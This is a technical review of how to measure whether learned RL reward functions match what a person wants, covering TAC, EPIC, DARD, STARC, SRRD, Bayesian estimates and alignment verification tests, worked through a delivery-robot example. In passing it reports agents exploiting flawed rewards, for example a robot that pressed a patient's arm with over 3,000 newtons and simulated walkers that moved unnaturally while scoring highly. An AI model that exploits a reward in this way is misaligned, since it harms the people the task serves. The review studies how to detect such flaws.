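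In Lunar Lander, landers trained with Soft-TAC rewards reached the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for cross-entropy, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two simulated robots, Reacher and Hopper, learned from the human ratings that Kharyal and colleagues had collected. Soft-TAC did slightly better than cross-entropy for both robots, though again not significantly, and both methods did much worse than training on the true reward. Hopper, for instance, averaged about 1,010 points with Soft-TAC, 990 with cross-entropy and 2,540 with the true reward.

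Lunar Lander also shows that a higher TAC need not mean better behaviour:

| Source of the reward function | TAC | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's default | 0.62 | 100% |
| A participant who saw TAC | 0.62 | 100% |
| A participant who did not | 0.68 | 0% |
| A participant who saw TAC | 0.73 | 17% |
| Ten models trained with cross-entropy | 0.80 to 0.85 | 50% on average |
| Ten models trained with Soft-TAC | 0.81 to 0.88 | 70% on average |

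All 20 learned reward functions scored higher than the default, but the landers trained with them were worse on average. One likely reason is that the expert also had to choose between failures, and preferred a quick crash to a long hover that wasted fuel before crashing. A reward function can score poorly on such pairs and still reward good landings correctly.

Another reason is that TAC doesn't measure how easily an agent can learn from a reward. The participant with 17% gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. An agent has to land safely by luck before it can learn anything from this reward. Potential-based shaping could help without changing the TAC score.

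In Gran Turismo, the researchers trained reward models for three driving styles. For fast driving, they labelled the pairs by lap time. Soft-TAC and cross-entropy reached nearly the same score (0.97 and 0.965), but the Soft-TAC agents lapped the 13.6-kilometre circuit in 271 seconds and the cross-entropy agents in 278. With the other weights fixed, the two methods learned very different weights for progress along the track, about 7 for Soft-TAC and 0.5 for cross-entropy.

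For timid driving, most of the Soft-TAC rewards scored -0.27, which means they contradicted more than 60% of the preferences used to learn them. Yet the agents did drive timidly, averaging 1.0 collisions per race against 4.4 with the default reward. Soft-TAC could change only the weights for overtaking and collisions, which may explain why it couldn't reproduce the full ranking. Under every method, the researchers also chose the most timid versions of each agent for testing, so the reward was not the only cause of the timid driving.

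### Judging learned rewards against a known one

A second reward function can also take the person's place in a TAC calculation. In September 2026, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* used TAC this way to evaluate a method for tasks where trial runs are expensive or dangerous. Language models first propose a small set of features. The method then invents trajectories by choosing totals for those features, collects preferences between the trajectories and learns the features' weights.

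The researchers ranked 500 simulated trajectories by both the learned reward and the true one. In a task where the agent gives insulin to a diabetic patient, the true reward put health risks first. A reward function that a language model wrote directly from a realistic description of this goal scored 0.27. The new method scored 0.85 from the same description, with a language model answering the preference questions. In the traffic task, direct prompting sometimes did just as well. With a very detailed description of a reward for average speed, direct prompting scored 1.00 and the new method scored 0.97.

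One reason the paper gives for using TAC instead of a test of trained policies is that TAC measures how a reward ranks all the trajectories, not only the best. But an agent is trained to find the trajectory with the highest return, so an error at the top of the ranking matters more than one in the middle. The 500 trajectories also came from agents trained on the true reward. That training does not select for behaviour that exploits a flaw in the learned reward, so the set may contain little of it.

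### What a single score hides

TAC counts a reversed pair in the same way whether the person would barely notice the difference or would be horrified by it. Two versions of the delivery robot make this clear:

| Robot's near-pass weight | Robot's order | Reversed pair | TAC | Route taken | Person's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | A, B, C | A and B | 0.33 | A | 8 |
| -100 | B, C, A | A and C | 0.33 | B | 0 |

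The person's returns for A and B differ by 8, but those for A and C differ by only 1. The first error also changes which route the robot takes, while the second involves two routes it would not take.

A reward function can score high even when its first choice is disastrous. Suppose it ranks the person's worst trajectory first and puts all the others in the right order. With n trajectories, it reverses n - 1 pairs and scores 1 - 4/n, which is 0.67 for 12 trajectories and 0.99 for 500. A larger set makes the score more precise as an average over pairs, but also makes this error harder to see.

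An assessor should report which trajectory comes first in each ranking and list the reversed pairs, so that the person can say which reversals matter. The set of trajectories should also include the trained agent's own behaviour, because that is what the person will get. In the Hungry-Thirsty study, 73% of participants liked the condition with the plot best, and one explained that it showed exactly which trajectories were aligned. Two participants liked the score on its own least, mainly because it gave too little detail.

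### Checks with a yes-or-no answer

TAC builds on work by Knox and MacGlashan, who described ways to detect whether a reward function is misaligned without measuring by how much. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), by Knox, Allievi and colleagues, had already included one such check. The assessor picks two trajectories that everyone would rank the same way and calculates whether their returns give the same ranking. For a car, one trajectory might be staying parked and the other driving well until a crash halfway to the destination.

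Knox reports that seven of nine published reward functions for autonomous driving gave a higher return for crashing than for staying parked. Rewards for progress can easily cause this. If a car earns 1 point for each of four steps forward and loses 1 point for crashing, it finishes with 3 points, while a parked car has 0.

When a reward function passes this check, the assessor can calculate how much risk it accepts. Let p be the probability of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

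p × G(success) + (1 - p) × G(crash) = G(parked)

In the paper's example, the returns are 10 for success, -10 for a crash and -5 for staying parked, which gives p = 0.25. Driving therefore has a higher expected return than staying parked whenever the car completes more than one trip for every three crashes. Since each crash happens halfway through a trip, the car drives (p/(1 - p) + 0.5) × the length of a trip per crash. For a 12-kilometre trip and p = 0.25, that is one crash every 10 kilometres. The designer can compare this figure with the crash rates of human drivers, as Knox does.

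In the TAC example with returns of 10, 0 and -50, the same calculation gives a p of 5/6, so the reward function favours driving whenever the car completes more than five trips per crash. TAC detected this problem because the gamble had a 10% chance of a crash, or nine trips per crash. With a 20% chance, the gamble's average return would be -2, so it would rank below staying parked and the same reward function would score 1. The indifference calculation finds the threshold regardless of which gamble the assessor includes.

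TAC is more useful for improving a reward function step by step, because a designer can see whether a change has helped. But a reward function could put the crash and the parked car in the wrong order and still score 0.97 on a set of 12 trajectories. So it makes sense to reject any reward function that fails an obvious check before using TAC to compare the rest.

These checks work only where people agree. The delivery robot would pass a test that compared two drives that were identical except for a spill in one. Whether avoiding three near passes is worth four extra minutes depends on the customer, so the assessor still needs that customer's ranking.

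## Distances between reward functions, and substitutes for the missing one

TAC compares whole trajectories and uses only their ranking. Reward distances compare two reward functions step by step, so they also account for the size of the rewards. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), and researchers later proposed two successors, DARD and STARC. An assessor can use all three without training an agent, but each requires two reward functions. A real person's true reward function cannot be observed, so the assessor has to find a substitute for it.

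The usual alternative is to train an agent on the reward function and watch what it does, but this can mislead. If the training fails, a good reward function looks bad. An agent with a bad reward function can also look aligned until its options change, as the delivery robot would until the roadworks on route A ended.

### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

EPIC works with transitions, which are single steps consisting of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. It first rewrites each reward function R in a canonical form, a standard version that is the same however a designer has shaped the rewards:

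C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γM(s′) - M(s) - γM̄

M(s) is the average reward for a step from s with a random action and next state, and M̄ is the average of M over all states. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers the reward for every step out of s by Φ(s), so it lowers M(s) by the same amount, and subtracting M(s) cancels the change. The term γM(s′) cancels the potential of the next state in the same way, and the last term removes a leftover constant.

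Suppose a robot can be in only two states, on the street or at the door, and can choose either for its next step. The discount factor is 0.5. The original reward is 1 for each step that ends at the door and 0 otherwise. The shaped version uses a potential of 0 for the street and -4 for the door.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street to street | 0 | 0 | -0.5 |
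| Street to door | 1 | -1 | 0.5 |
| Door to street | 0 | 4 | -0.5 |
| Door to door | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |

Under the shaped reward, the best policy is still to go to the door and stay, even though the robot loses a point for arriving and gains 4 for leaving. Staying at the door earns 3 points per step, while going back and forth earns 4 and -1 in turn. For the step from street to door, the canonical form of the shaped reward uses M(street) = (0 - 1)/2 = -0.5, M(door) = (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5 and M̄ = 1.5. The result is -1 + 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5 - 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.5, the same as for the original reward.

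EPIC then calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a set of transitions and converts it to a distance:

D = √((1 - ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that rise and fall together, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant does not change the distance. In the two-state example, the raw rewards have a correlation of -0.24 and a Pearson distance of 0.79, but their EPIC distance is 0.

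The delivery robot's three routes illustrate the second step. The person's returns are -18, -10 and -19, and the robot's are -9, -10 and -16. Their correlation is 0.47, so the distance is √((1 - 0.47)/2) = 0.51. This example simplifies EPIC, which compares canonical rewards for single steps, including steps outside the three routes.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* uses this simplified version as a baseline and calls it episode return correlation. It is less reliable when trajectories start in different places. In a simulation of an agent moving along a line, it gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, while EPIC gave less than 0.001. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) also reduces EPIC to a plain correlation for rewards that depend only on the state.

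The simplified distance changes gradually as we vary the robot's near-pass weight, whereas the regret jumps:

| Robot's near-pass weight | Distance from the person's returns | Person's regret |
|---|---|---|
| -1 | 0.51 | 8 |
| -1.3 | 0.46 | 8 |
| -1.4 | 0.44 | 0 |
| -4 | 0 | 0 |
| -100 | 0.39 | 0 |

TAC gave the first and last robots the same score, 0.33, so the distance separates them better. But an assessor could not tell from distances of 0.46 and 0.44 that one robot takes the wrong route and the other the right one.

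### The transitions decide what EPIC can detect

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* tested EPIC in a simulated maze where an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. The researchers learned four reward functions from synthetic data based on the true reward. They also designed a fifth, called Mirage, that matches the true reward everywhere except at one remote spot, where it gives more reward than at the goal. They then trained agents on each reward in a second maze with the wall in a different position.

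| Reward function | EPIC distance, random driving | EPIC distance, random and expert driving | True return in the new maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | -6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | -6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | -5.0 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, using states | 0.57 | 0.40 | -22.7 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, using states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | -29.0 |
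| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | -29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance accompanied a good return, even in a maze that the distance calculation had not used. The method failed on the Mirage reward when it relied on random driving, which rarely reached the remote spot. Mirage looked almost perfect, yet agents trained on it did worst. Adding expert drives, which got past the wall, revealed the error. An assessor should therefore include both good and aimless behaviour, much as with the trajectories for TAC.

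EPIC can also reveal differences that a test of trained agents would miss. Two of the paper's reward functions for a nine-square grid lead to the same best path if the agent always moves where it intends to. If the agent sometimes slips, one of them makes it worth taking a detour to avoid a cliff. The EPIC distance between the two is 0.27, whether or not the assessor has considered that the agent might slip.

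### DARD: leave out impossible steps

EPIC averages rewards over random next states, including ones the agent could never reach in a single step. For a delivery robot, it would need the reward for jumping from the depot straight to the customer's door. A hand-written formula might give a sensible value, but a neural network trained on real drives could return an arbitrary value because its training data contains no such jumps.

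Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, avoid most of these steps with a transition model, which predicts where each action leads. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses a different canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) - R(s, A, S′) - γR(S′, A, S″)]

E is the average over random actions A. S′ is a state reached by taking A in s, and S″ is a state reached by taking A in s′. The last term may still contain an impossible step from S′ to S″, but the two states are at least near each other. The second stage uses the same Pearson distance as EPIC.

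As a check, Wulfe and colleagues built a reward function that is correct for possible transitions and random for impossible ones. In a task where an agent must avoid bouncing balls, this function's distance from the true reward was 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD. Agents trained on this function did at least as well as agents trained on the true reward. The table shows the results for two kinds of learned reward, using transitions from random actions.

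| Task and source of the reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing balls, reward labels | 0.69 | 0.03 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing balls, preferences | 0.70 | 0.11 | 10.8 |
| Robot arm, reward labels | 0.18 | 0.05 | 82.3 |
| Robot arm, preferences | 0.17 | 0.06 | 32.8 |

EPIC ranks the two robot-arm rewards in the wrong order, and DARD ranks them correctly. But distances as close as 0.05 and 0.06 give little indication that one agent earns less than half as much as the other.

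Unlike EPIC, DARD also relies on the environment staying the same. It works poorly when all the steps available from a state have nearly the same reward, as with a robot that moves a few millimetres at a time and is rewarded for getting closer to its target. The comparison then measures mostly noise.

### STARC: compare what the agent can affect

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, argue that EPIC and DARD both leave too much in the canonical form. Their alternative is a family of distances called Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), calculated in three steps:

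1. Canonicalise. A function c removes shaping and also "redistribution", which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.
2. Normalise. Divide c(R) by a measure of its size, n, so that the scale of the rewards no longer matters. If c(R) is zero everywhere, leave it as it is.
3. Measure. Calculate an ordinary distance m between the two results.

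As a formula,

d(R₁, R₂) = m(c(R₁)/n(c(R₁)), c(R₂)/n(c(R₂)))

One suitable canonical form uses the value V(s), the average return from state s under some fixed policy, such as random driving:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) - V(s) + γV(S′)]

Here E averages over the states S′ that the action may lead to. In the two-state example, random driving gives values of 1 and 1 under the original reward and 1 and 5 under the shaped one. Both rewards again end up with the values in the last column of the table.

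Removing redistribution matters when chance affects the reward. Suppose the person's reward and the robot's reward both give 100 points at each step if the sun shines next and take away 100 if it rains, with equal probability whatever the robot does. The person's reward also gives 1 point for using the pavement and takes away 1 for using the road, and the robot's does the reverse. If the transitions cover all combinations of weather and route equally, the correlation is 0.9998 and the EPIC distance is only 0.01, because the weather causes nearly all the variation in both rewards. Yet the robot always uses the road, when the person wants it to use the pavement. STARC averages over the weather before comparing the rewards, which leaves two exact opposites, so the distance between them is the greatest possible.

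### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues use two properties to judge a distance. Let J₁(π) be the average return of policy π under R₁, and J₂(π) its average return under R₂. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, for any two reward functions and any policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) - J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ - min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

If the distance is small, switching to a policy that R₂ prefers can reduce the R₁ return by only a small fraction of the gap between the best and worst returns achievable under R₁.

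A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two reward functions, some pair of policies has J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) and

J₁(π₁) - J₁(π₂) ≥ L × (max J₁ - min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

A large distance then guarantees that some such switch loses a lot of reward. The definition also requires a distance of 0 between any two rewards that each give all policies the same value. Together, soundness and completeness ensure that the distance is small exactly when even the worst such switch loses little reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance has both properties, and that any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors.

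EPIC has a regret bound too, but it is not the one an assessor wants. Suppose the agent follows the best policy for its own reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proves that the regret under the person's reward R is at most

16K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 - γ)

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the person's rewards and K is larger when the sample under-represents transitions that the two best policies make. The problem is ‖R‖, which can be huge even when the agent's choices hardly affect the return. With γ = 0.9, the pavement robot can lose the person at most 20 points, and it does lose all 20. The bound permits a loss of at least 320, because it includes the size of the weather rewards. It remains true but tells the assessor nothing. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is neither sound nor complete.

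They also show that DARD can fail to be complete. In their example, an agent moves around a loop of three states whatever action it takes. Two reward functions give 0 for every possible step and differ only on impossible ones, so they rank all policies the same way, but their DARD distance is above 0.

The STARC guarantee covers policies that no trained agent would follow, which is a drawback for an assessor. For example, the delivery robot with a near-pass weight of -100 chooses route B and causes no regret. But it would prefer route C to a lottery with a 64% chance of B and a 36% chance of A. Switching from the lottery to C would lose the person about 6 of a possible 9 points. A sound distance must allow for this loss, even though a robot free to choose B would never make the switch. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and suggest that a weaker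 one might permit more lenient distances.

They tested 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. Regret here had its usual meaning, the loss from following the best policy for the wrong reward.

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, same size and distance measures as EPIC | 0.856 |
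| STARC, using absolute values instead of squares | 0.873 |

The choice of size and distance measures mattered a great deal for EPIC's canonical form. With one combination, the correlation dropped to 0.052.

STARC is harder to use in large environments because the assessor has to estimate the values V. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy as 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 2, although the correct distance is 0. Their estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true one. This ranking is correct, but an assessor who saw only the 0.90 would have rejected a perfect reward function. They think the error arose because noise always increases the sum of absolute differences. Estimates from this method are therefore better for ranking reward functions than for setting a pass mark.

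### When there are few transitions to compare

An assessor with a log of real drives does not have rewards for every possible transition. A grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 possible transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) studies how the distances change when most transitions are missing.

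The usual estimate of EPIC divides a sum of rewards by the number of transitions there would be if none were missing, so missing transitions count as zeros and part of the shaping remains. In a demonstration with eight states, every step had a true reward of 1 plus random shaping, and its canonical reward should always have been 0. Over 1,000 simulations, the standard deviation of the canonical reward was 0 with all transitions present, 2.84 with about a third missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

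Nyanhongo and colleagues propose the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), which bases its averages on the states that actually follow one another in the sample and adds four terms that cancel leftover shaping. They prove that SRRD's worst-case shaping error is half of DARD's and a third of EPIC's. The proof assumes that both samples contain the same transitions and are missing very few of the kind the agent actually makes.

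In simulations on a 20 × 20 grid, the researchers compared samples from a reward function and a shaped copy, so the distance should have been 0. When agents could move only to neighbouring squares, the samples covered less than 10% of conceivable transitions. In that case, EPIC did almost no better than comparing the raw rewards, while SRRD came much closer to 0.

Nyanhongo and colleagues criticise STARC for depending on values, which can take about as much computation to obtain as the policy training that reward distances are meant to avoid. SRRD avoids that computation but, unlike STARC, does not remove redistribution. SRRD seems the better choice for an assessor with a short log and a shaped reward, while STARC is better suited to a simulator that can generate as many steps as needed.

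### What can stand in for the person's reward

In most of these experiments, the researchers had written the true reward themselves. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends reward distances when the data include true rewards, and recent papers use them this way. For example, *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains models that judge behaviour from images, and reports that training brought them closer to the true reward in every simulated environment tested.

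Even a simulator's official reward can be a poor substitute for what people want. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which language models write reward functions and revise them after seeing how the trained agents behave. In its experiments, 9 of 67 simulated humanoids trained to walk or crawl earned more than 75% of the official reward, but two of the researchers rated all nine unnatural. A robot that scored well for scratching a patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

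*A reward inferred from the person's data.* The simplest substitute is to estimate the person's weights from their choices or demonstrations and measure the distance to that estimate. Suppose the assessor knows only that the person chose route B. As shown earlier, weights of -1, -2 and -4 fit this choice, and so do weights of -1, -100 and -10. The table uses the simplified distance between returns.

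| Weights for minutes, near passes and spills | Distance to the robot | Distance to the person's real weights |
|---|---|---|
| -1, -2, -4 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| -1, -100, -10 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| -1, -4, -10 (the person's own) | 0.51 | 0 |

Either estimate would make the robot look worse than it is. By the triangle inequality, the robot's distance from the estimate differs from its distance from the person by at most the distance between the estimate and the person. With the first estimate, the true distance must therefore lie between 0.75 - 0.31 = 0.44 and the maximum of 1. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* recommends this approach for benchmarks whose true reward is expensive to consult, since researchers can build a close estimate once and use it for every later comparison. But with a real person, nobody can calculate the distance between the estimate and the person, so the distance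 to an inferred reward shows only how well the agent matches the estimate.

Rewards inferred from demonstrations may also encode habits as if they were preferences. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) inferred separate rewards for different ways of reaching a target with a simulated arm. Each reward penalised the other ways, although the true reward depended only on the fingertip's distance from the target. The inferred rewards were therefore far from the true one, but taking the highest of them at each step gave a closer match. If a customer always demonstrates deliveries along the same side of the street, an assessor should ask whether the other side would be just as good.

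*Rewards inferred separately.* An assessor can also infer two rewards, either from separate halves of the person's answers or by applying two inference methods to the same answers, and measure the distance between them. If the two estimates are 0.6 apart, at least one must be 0.3 or more from the person's reward, again by the triangle inequality.

A small distance between two estimates shows only that they are consistent with each other. The two estimates in the table are 0.08 apart, but both are more than 0.3 from the person's real weights. They agree because both rely on the same choice of B, which reveals little about how the person ranks A and C. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* suggests clustering learned rewards and argues that larger clusters are more likely to be correct, since several methods arrived at a similar result. This is reasonable when the methods make different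 mistakes, but not when they all learn from the same biased answers.

Distances between inferred rewards can still help to tell people or agents apart. Nyanhongo and colleagues inferred rewards from the behaviour of different agents, then identified the agent behind each new reward by finding the most similar known ones. They did this in seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each, three of them inferred from behaviour. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations of domain and reward type, and than DARD in 24. Its accuracy ranged from 50% to 94%. This suggests that inferred rewards contain information about whoever produced the behaviour, even when nobody knows the true reward, although an inferred reward could be distinctive enough to identify an agent and still be wrong.

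*A distribution over possible rewards.* The third substitute gives a probability to every reward the person might have. After each answer, Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's probability by how likely a person with those weights would be to give that answer, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. The expected distance is the agent's distance from each candidate, averaged using these probabilities.

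Suppose the person's near-pass weight is equally likely to be -1 or -4, and the assessor knows the other two weights. The robot's weight is -1, which puts it at distance 0 from the first candidate and 0.51 from the second, so the expected distance is 0.26. The person then chooses B over A. Under the usual choice model, someone with a weight of -4 would almost certainly make that choice, while someone with a weight of -1 would make it 27% of the time. The probability of -4 rises to 1/(1 + 0.27) = 0.79, and the expected distance rises to 0.40.

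There is a 79% chance that the distance is 0.51 and a 21% chance that it is 0. No candidate is at the average distance of 0.40 from the robot, so an assessor should report both possibilities alongside the average. The average also depends on the initial probabilities, the list of features and the model of how people answer, which may be wrong.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) considers the worst case over all rewards compatible with the data instead of an average, which requires no probabilities but can be very pessimistic. If the assessor knows only that a minute has weight -1, that the other weights are not positive and that B is the person's best route, the robot's distance from the person could be anywhere between 0.07 and 0.90. A single choice barely narrows the distance, so the assessor needs to ask more questions.

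### Choosing questions that make the candidates agree

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* uses the third substitute to decide which questions to ask. Ideally, a robot would ask whatever brings its learned reward closest to the person's true one. Since it cannot calculate that, it draws two candidates from its current probabilities, treats one as the truth and the other as the learned reward, and measures how well they agree. The best question is the one that should leave such pairs in closest agreement, on average, once the person has answered:

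choose Q to maximise Σ_q E[P(q | Q, w) P(q | Q, w′) f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | Q, w)]

Here q is a possible answer to question Q, w and w′ are the two candidates, and the averages E use the probabilities from before the question is asked. The function f is any measure of alignment the designer chooses, such as negative EPIC distance. The fraction gives more weight to pairs of candidates that would both make the answer likely.

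In the example with two possible near-pass weights, the average distance between two randomly drawn candidates starts at 0.26. Asking about A and B should reduce it to 0.11, and asking about A and C only to 0.22. Asking about B and C would leave it unchanged. The question about A and B also has the highest information gain, the measure described earlier.

The two rules rank questions differently when some weights don't affect the robot's future work. Suppose the near-pass and spill weights each have two equally likely values, and the robot is about to start delivering only sealed parcels, which cannot spill. A question that settled either weight would yield one bit of information, so information gain would rank the two questions equally. With f measured on the new deliveries, the robot would ask about near passes, because candidates that differ only in the spill weight already agree on those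 deliveries. Information gain is a special case of the general rule, with f set to the log of a candidate's probability after the answer.

The researchers tested the method with simulated people whose answers matched their true reward about 95% of the time. In each experiment, the robot or program learned in one setting and had to apply the reward in another:

- In an artificial task with 15 features, 10 of the features had a different distribution in the new setting.
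- A simulated arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient, and then a different model of arm had to use the learned reward.
- A program learned what counts as good writing from comments on a veterinary forum and applied it to a philosophy forum.

With the same number of questions, the new rule learned better-aligned rewards than information gain in all three tasks. The researchers could use EPIC as the measure only for the feeding arm, because the other tasks had no individual steps. With EPIC, the rule beat information gain on all three alignment measures they tried there. In the writing task, choosing questions by log-likelihood led to better rankings than choosing them by a measure of the rankings themselves, so the measure used for scoring may not always be the best one for choosing questions. The researchers suggest that this may be because the rule plans only one question ahead.

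When the candidates agree closely, further questions would change little, but the candidates may still be wrong. The method assumes that at least one candidate predicts the person's answers about as well as their true reward would. If every candidate ignored noise at night, they could agree perfectly and all be wrong about a customer who cares about it. Agreement among the candidates also does not show that the robot's current reward is aligned, so the assessor must measure that reward's distance from each candidate, as in the expected distance above.

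The 2024 method can keep track of all the probabilities only if the reward has few enough parameters, and its researchers left large neural networks to future work. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) removes part of that obstacle by keeping a probability distribution over neural-network rewards while choosing questions. Not all new work aims for behavioural agreement. *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026) still picks the question that reveals most about the weights.

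## Pass-or-fail tests and bounds on the loss

An assessor deciding whether a robot may start work needs a yes or a no, and a reward distance of 0.51 does not provide one. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown and colleagues propose a test for agents, like a driver's test, with as few questions as possible. An agent passes if it would choose the behaviour that is best for the person, no matter how much its reward weights differ from the person's. If nobody can state the person's reward, the assessor can make a pessimistic estimate of how much the person might lose, and approve the agent only if that estimate is small enough.

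### Which weights pass

An agent is exactly aligned if every policy that is best under its own reward is also best under the person's. The reverse need not hold, so if the person likes two routes equally, an agent that always takes the first one passes. But if the person prefers the second route, an agent that is indifferent between them fails, because it might take the first. An agent whose reward is zero everywhere fails for the same reason.

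For linear rewards, the agent's weights w′ pass if, in every state s,

w′·(μ(s, a) - μ(s, b)) > 0

for each action a that is best for the person and each action b that is not. Here μ(s, a) contains the average discounted feature totals that follow from taking action a in state s and then acting as the person would like. Each inequality divides the possible weights along a flat boundary, and the weights that pass are on the correct side of every boundary.

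The delivery robot faces only one decision, so its test is short. Suppose a minute has weight -1, a near pass -x and a spill -y. As shown earlier, preferring B to A requires x > 4/3, and preferring B to C requires x + y > 5. The robot has x = 1 and y = 10, so it meets the second condition but fails the first. Changing its near-pass weight to -1.3 would raise the cosine to 0.97, but the robot would still fail. It would pass with a near-pass weight of -100, even though the cosine would be 0.46.

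The questions "A or C?" and "B or C?" would not have caught the faulty robot, because it gives the same answers as the person. A good robot can even fail the first question. A robot with a near-pass weight of -100 prefers C to A, while the person prefers A to C, but this robot would take neither.

Larger tasks produce many more inequalities. A grid of 81 squares with four actions and one best action per square has 243, and many may be redundant. Suppose the delivery robot could also take route D, with eight minutes and two near passes. Preferring B to D requires x > 1, which is already true if x > 4/3. A computer can find redundant inequalities by linear programming. For each inequality, it calculates how small the left side can get while the others hold. Without the inequality for D, x still can't fall below 4/3, so the program drops it. Without the inequality for A, x could fall to 1, so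 the program keeps it.

Choosing the right pairs matters more than asking about many. Twelve routes form 66 pairs, but only 11 of these include the person's best route. If the robot wrongly prefers exactly one route to the best one, asking about those 11 pairs is certain to reveal the mistake. Eleven pairs drawn at random from the 66 would include the one that reveals it only one time in six.

### What the agent reveals

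The form of the test depends on what the assessor can find out about the agent:

| Access to the agent | Test | Result for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights | Check them against every inequality | x = 1, so it fails |
| Its reward for chosen steps | Collect enough different steps to solve for the weights | Steps of one minute, plain, with a near pass and with a spill, earn -1, -2 and -11. The weights are therefore -1, -1 and -10, and it fails |
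| Its preferences between trajectories | Ask one question for each inequality that remains | It prefers A to B, so it fails |
| Its actions only | Place it in chosen states and watch | It takes route A, so it fails |

The first three tests can establish exact alignment if the agent is rational, meaning that it acts optimally for the reward its answers reflect. A robot with the right weights and a faulty planner would pass all three and still drive badly, so the assessor should also watch it drive.

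An assessor who can only watch what an agent does is limited to heuristic tests. If roadworks closed route A, the robot would take B and pass, while an assessor with access to its preferences could still ask about A. An agent indifferent between a good route and a bad one may also happen to take the good one during the test.

### Allowing a small loss

Exact alignment can be too strict. Suppose a side street opens and creates route E, which takes seven minutes and involves one near pass. The robot now prefers E, which returns -8 under its own weights. Under the person's weights, E returns -11, which is 1 below B. The robot still fails the exact test, which now requires a near pass to be worse than three minutes. But the person loses the equivalent of only one minute when the robot takes E instead of B.

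In the approximate version, a policy passes if, from every state, its regret under the person's reward is at most a tolerance ε. With a tolerance of 2, routes B and E are both acceptable, so the robot must prefer at least one of them to both A and C. It prefers E to both and passes. If the side street closes, the same robot goes back to route A, whose regret exceeds the tolerance by 6.

A test result applies to the map on which the assessor tested the robot. But Brown and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a test of fixed length can verify exact or approximate alignment across infinitely many environments. This is possible, for example, when the assessor has access to the robot's weights, because if they are a positive multiple of the person's, the robot and the person agree about the best policy on every map with the same features.

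### When the person has no explicit reward

With a real person, the assessor has to build the test from choices or demonstrations. If the person prefers trajectory T₁ to T₂, any weights w that fit this answer satisfy w·(φ(T₁) - φ(T₂)) ≥ 0. An agent passes if its weights fit all the answers collected so far. A pass is weaker evidence of alignment than in the previous case, because many other weights also fit those answers.

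*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares how much different kinds of feedback narrow down the weights. In an example with five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible weights, followed by choices between trajectories, corrections of a trajectory, and emergency stops. With unlimited feedback, choices left the smallest set and demonstrations came third.

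The delivery routes show how this reversal can happen. A demonstration of B implies that B is better than both A and C, while a single choice between two routes shows only one of these. But more demonstrations on this map would never show whether the person prefers A or C, since they would always take B. The answer to "A or C?" adds the condition y > 2x + 1, which would decide the route if B were closed.

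Larian and colleagues also show that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. For instance, weights of -1, -2 and -10 rank all three delivery routes as the person does. But if the choice on a new street is between three extra minutes and one near pass, a robot with these weights chooses the near pass, while the person would choose the extra minutes. Their teaching method therefore first selects environments that reveal different things about the reward, then selects informative feedback within each that takes little effort to give. With the same budget, it led to substantially lower regret in new environments than uniform teaching did. The method is for teaching agents, but an assessor could choose test maps the same way.

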